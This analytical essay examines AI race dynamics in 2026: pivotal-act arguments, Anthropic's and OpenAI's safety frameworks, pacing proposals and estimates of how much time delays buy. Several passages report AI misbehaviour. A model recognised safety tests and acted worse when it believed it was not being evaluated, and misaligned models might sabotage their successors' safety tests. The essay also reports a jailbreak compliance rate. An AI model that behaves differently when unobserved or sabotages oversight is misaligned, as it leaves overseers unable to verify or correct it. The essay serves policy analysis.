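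Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test shows a large difference in protection against misuse, but it does not show that American developers are better at aligning a superhuman system, which nobody has yet done.

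A country that leads in AI can use its lead to be more cautious only if it lets the lead shrink. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half its normal speed, while China keeps its pace. China catches up after 24 months, and the United States gains 12 extra months for safety work. If the United States insists on staying six months ahead, it gains only six extra months. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, so the United States has not yet used any of it for caution.

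### Does the case about China hold up?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

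The first part of this is a little unfair, because Amodei does describe how domination might work, through swarms of armed drones, cyberattacks and strikes on nuclear forces. The last question is harder to answer, because the more powerful the system has to be for the lead to be decisive, the less confident its owner can be that it is safe. This is Tegmark's main objection to the entente. He thinks nobody is on course to control AGI in time, so the winner of the race would probably lose control of what it built.

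*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes a different step. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The article replies that governing itself in an authoritarian way does not make a country a threat to others. That distinction is fair, but the argument for staying ahead depends only on a real chance that whoever gained overwhelming power would misuse it, whether or not China is unusually aggressive.

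China could say the same about the United States. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) calls another of his essays "Cold War logic in AI clothing", because the cooperation he describes is mainly among democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The earlier worry about pivotal acts applies here too, since a state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to race or to sabotage the leader.

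*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports taking restraint seriously, but warns that international limits on AI could concentrate power, centralise development, and unwisely give up ground to authoritarian regimes.

### What separates these plans from a pivotal act

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to build a series of models rather than depend on one decisive act. They sell each model, learn from how people use it and spend the revenue on building the next. They can usually correct a model that misbehaves, so they do not have to get everything right on the first critical try until much later.

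They also leave it to others to stop careless rivals. Amodei writes that the worst AI companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. In a pivotal-act plan, the leader's own AI would solve that problem. Amodei instead relies on legislation at home and export controls abroad, and hopes for some agreement with China. He therefore mostly rejects the premise that only a superhuman system can stop everyone else, but he thinks a country would need comparable AI of its own to defend itself against an autocracy that had powerful AI.

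Amodei is also more optimistic than people who favour pivotal acts. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and he thinks humanity's odds are good. Given his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, taking a 50% risk of destroying the world would be indefensible.

Both kinds of plan involve pressure to keep going with systems that nobody can fully check. Amodei acknowledges this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal beliefs so that it no longer thought it was being evaluated, it behaved worse. He concludes that testing before release is "not firm ground to stand on". The companies still plan to build more powerful systems, partly because they believe less careful developers would otherwise get there first.

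Both plans also require the leader to judge how careful it is. Amodei at least applies his worries about power to his own side. He lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, though he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger.

### A justification for racing?

Many critics think the companies' argument mainly serves to justify what they already want to do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about. It is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei is very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay the share sale. He thinks the company's moral concerns and its self-interest cannot be aligned. Trent suspects that "pacing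 the frontier" would protect existing frontier companies from new competitors.

A financial motive is a good reason to want someone else to check an argument, even though it does not make the argument wrong. Karpf doubts that Anthropic's arrangements for such checks are enough. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which an evaluator invited by the company cannot do.

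The companies argue that abstaining would leave the field to people who care less about safety. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that too much caution must not leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier. In September 2026, Amodei added that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

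This is a reasonable reply to someone who wants one careful company to quit, because its competitors would gain customers and staff, and governments would lose a source of warnings from inside the industry. It is a much weaker reply to Lifland, who wants everyone to stop together, or to Mowshowitz, who thinks a careful company could stay in the field without leading it. Any company that considers itself more careful than its competitors could also make the same argument, so we can't use it to decide which of them should lead.

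The most important difference between Anthropic's position and a pivotal act may be what the company says it would do if alignment turned out to be too hard. Anthropic says in *Core views* that if AI safety proves essentially unsolvable, nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI, and its own role would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. Amodei repeated in November that if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". A developer following the pivotal-act argument might deploy its system in that situation, because its rivals' systems would be at least as dangerous.

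Unless authoritarian states also stop, that promise conflicts with his insistence that they must not be first. If the evidence were overwhelming, the conflict might disappear, because China wouldn't benefit from an AI that nobody can control either. But Anthropic warns that signs of the pessimistic case may be sudden and hard to spot. If the evidence only raised the company's estimate of the danger from 10% to 30%, it could still decide that a Chinese lead would be worse, and keep building.

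## Do developers hold back when safety is unproven?

If fear of rivals pushes developers to use systems they cannot verify, their conduct should show it. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both say in theirs what they might do if a competitor were less careful. In autumn 2026, Anthropic also slowed down a little, although no law required it to.

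### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In announcing the latest version, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", it "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it would:

- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had really changed
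- admit publicly that it was making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

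Unlike a pivotal act, a release under the clause would do nothing to stop the dangerous system someone else has already released, though it may add little harm. Fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor explains the clause better than a wish to prevent a catastrophe. The four conditions would limit the damage, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the chief executives of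 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives the reasoning in more detail. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its pledge because it expected its rivals to go ahead in this way, though it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

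The policy now separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, it thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state would gain little from stealing or misusing the model, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic says of these industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plan is to log and analyse all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that outsiders review.

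Anthropic makes some promises that depend on its competitors. Most apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead" |
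| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and cannot make a strong safety argument | No specific commitment to delay |

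Anthropic promises least when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that the argument for a pivotal act describes. Its two promises to delay may also seldom apply. One requires clear evidence that nobody else is close. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have that evidence. The other, to match its competitors, no longer binds Anthropic if even one of them is careless.

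However, the policy does not require Anthropic to go ahead. The company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

The timing of the change gives critics some reason for suspicion. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It replaced the policy two weeks later, when the old policy's demanding requirements were close to taking effect. But the new policy also introduced the risk reports, one of which led to METR's critical review.

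People also disagree about how much the earlier promises meant. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant pointed out that early writing about such policies had mentioned "escape clauses". Another replied that a promise to delay if necessary would be odd wording if it meant delaying only when everyone else did.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development:

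1. Each leading company lets embedded evaluators from groups such as METR check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

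Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. That step makes promises easier to check but does not slow anyone down by itself. The steps that would slow the pace depend on other companies and governments.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because AI was then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from it. He compares studying those systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

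The companies' first joint commitment after his essay was much weaker than this. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

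None of these controls limits how fast a company may go. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and he said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside audits could still ease companies' fear that their rivals are cutting corners, but only if the companies trust the auditors.

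OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. The limit would be based partly on "perplexity", which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. Pachocki lists several problems with the idea, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the fact that models can improve after pretraining, the first stage of training.

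Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. Companies would also keep discovering better methods during the limit, and could catch up quickly once someone lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues think current models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers without better pretraining. They still support the limit, because a weak common limit would slow progress somewhat and companies could strengthen it later.

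Pachocki is proposing a common limit that would slow OpenAI down together with its competitors, but the proposal does not commit OpenAI to slowing down alone.

### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

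Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make later models more capable. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

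These measures deal with different uses of AI, and the uses carry different dangers.

| Use of a new model | Main danger | Anthropic's restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing it as a product | Customers misuse it | General release paused |
| Using it inside the company to build better AI | It sabotages its successors or the tests of their safety, or progress outruns safety work | 14-day wait |
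| Using it to disable rivals' projects | It causes a catastrophe or starts a war | None needed so far: no developer is known to have announced such a plan |

The delay in pretraining comes before any of these uses, because it postpones the model itself.

A pause on releases is the easiest kind of restraint for outsiders to see, but it does little about a misaligned model inside the company. Anthropic warns in its policy that, in the near term, sabotage by misaligned AI is most likely to be a problem at AI companies that use their own models heavily. A developer could also prepare a pivotal act without releasing anything. Internal use is therefore a better test of whether companies hold back when they cannot verify a system. Anthropic's restraint on internal use has so far amounted to two weeks per model.

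Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is between a sixth and a quarter as long. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint the company will accept when its competitors have to accept it too.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these measures using its model of how AI automates AI research. The model produces a wide range of possible futures, and the project compared the median results with and without each measure. In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

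On that estimate, Anthropic would make up about 95% of the six weeks. The estimate rests on the assumption that the company stops pretraining but continues its other research. It can improve its methods in the meantime and use them when it starts training the delayed model in January.

Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the wait recurs. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for two milestones and a separate estimate from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's latest model.

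| Wait before internal research use | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90 days) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait are generous because they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, while Amodei proposed it only for significantly more capable models. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect stays modest because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Their four-month figure is well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

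The delay in pretraining may be more useful than the figure of two or three days implies. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that does not exist yet, so Anthropic has six more weeks to improve its security before it has a more valuable model to protect. If a thief would otherwise have given the model to a careless rival, preventing the theft could matter far more than when Anthropic reaches a given level of ability.

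Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another answered that if the company were using the pause as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

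### Is slowing down at home enough?

Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, while Lifland thinks this would probably take an agreement with China.

By Amodei's own numbers, the domestic plan leaves little margin. He says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they all slowed to half speed and China did not, they would gain only six to 12 extra months for safety work before China caught up, which is at most the low end of the year or two he wants. If tighter export controls widened the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic has estimated, the same slowdown would provide the full year or two.

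So the plan could work, but only if the export controls succeed and the alignment work can be finished in a year or two, which Lifland doubts is enough time. The disagreement is more about alignment than about China, and nobody has good evidence for how long the remaining work will take. If Lifland is right, the United States would use up its lead and still have to choose between deploying an unverified system and letting a rival go first.

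Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would have the government block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving the government that power but would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He expects that, given the current science of risk assessment, deciding whether a model is safe enough will be a contested judgement call. Inspectors could measure computing power more objectively, though a cap would also slow down some harmless research.

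### Money or fear of a worse developer?

A company might keep going because it would lose customers, investors and staff if it stopped, or because it believes a more dangerous developer would take its place. The argument for a pivotal act depends on the second motive, since a company that only wanted to make money would have little reason to risk everyone's life to stop its rivals.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the fear of a worse developer. Suppose Anthropic thinks things would go well about 80% of the time if it moved quickly, but only 60% of the time if another company did. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing, even though a 20% chance of disaster is enormous. The pivotal-act argument has the same structure, with a 20% risk from acting and a 40% risk by default. But a company that profits from continuing has an incentive to believe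 that the gap is large.

A company that mainly feared worse developers would rather give up sales than fall behind in research, while one that mainly wanted revenue would try to keep releasing products. In November, Anthropic paused releases but continued research, which fits the fear of rivals slightly better. This is weak evidence, though, because stronger models also bring in more money later.

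Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when it announced the delay. The company had joined the stock market 11 days earlier, on November 19, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or liked a company that seemed careful. Either way, commercial pressure did not prevent a six-week delay, but the delay does not show whether Anthropic would accept a serious loss.

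Pressure from critics may also explain some of the restraint. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 people calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A company that relies on its reputation for safety to recruit staff has a commercial reason to respond to such criticism.

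In September, Amodei warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and argued that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November, he said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

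The evidence that competition weakens restraint is fairly strong. Anthropic dropped a pledge because of its competitors, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards because of them, and both want common rules for the larger sacrifices. It is much less clear that fear of a worse developer also weakens restraint, apart from ordinary commercial rivalry, because most of the evidence for that fear is what the companies say about themselves. OpenAI's clause looks mostly commercial. Anthropic's policy looks more mixed, since the company promises to delay when it has a clear lead, which is when delaying would be safest but also when selling the model might be most profitable.

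January will be a better test. Anthropic has said it could extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then. If it does so while OpenAI or a Chinese company trains a stronger model, it will have accepted a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. If it starts training on time, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether the work was finished.
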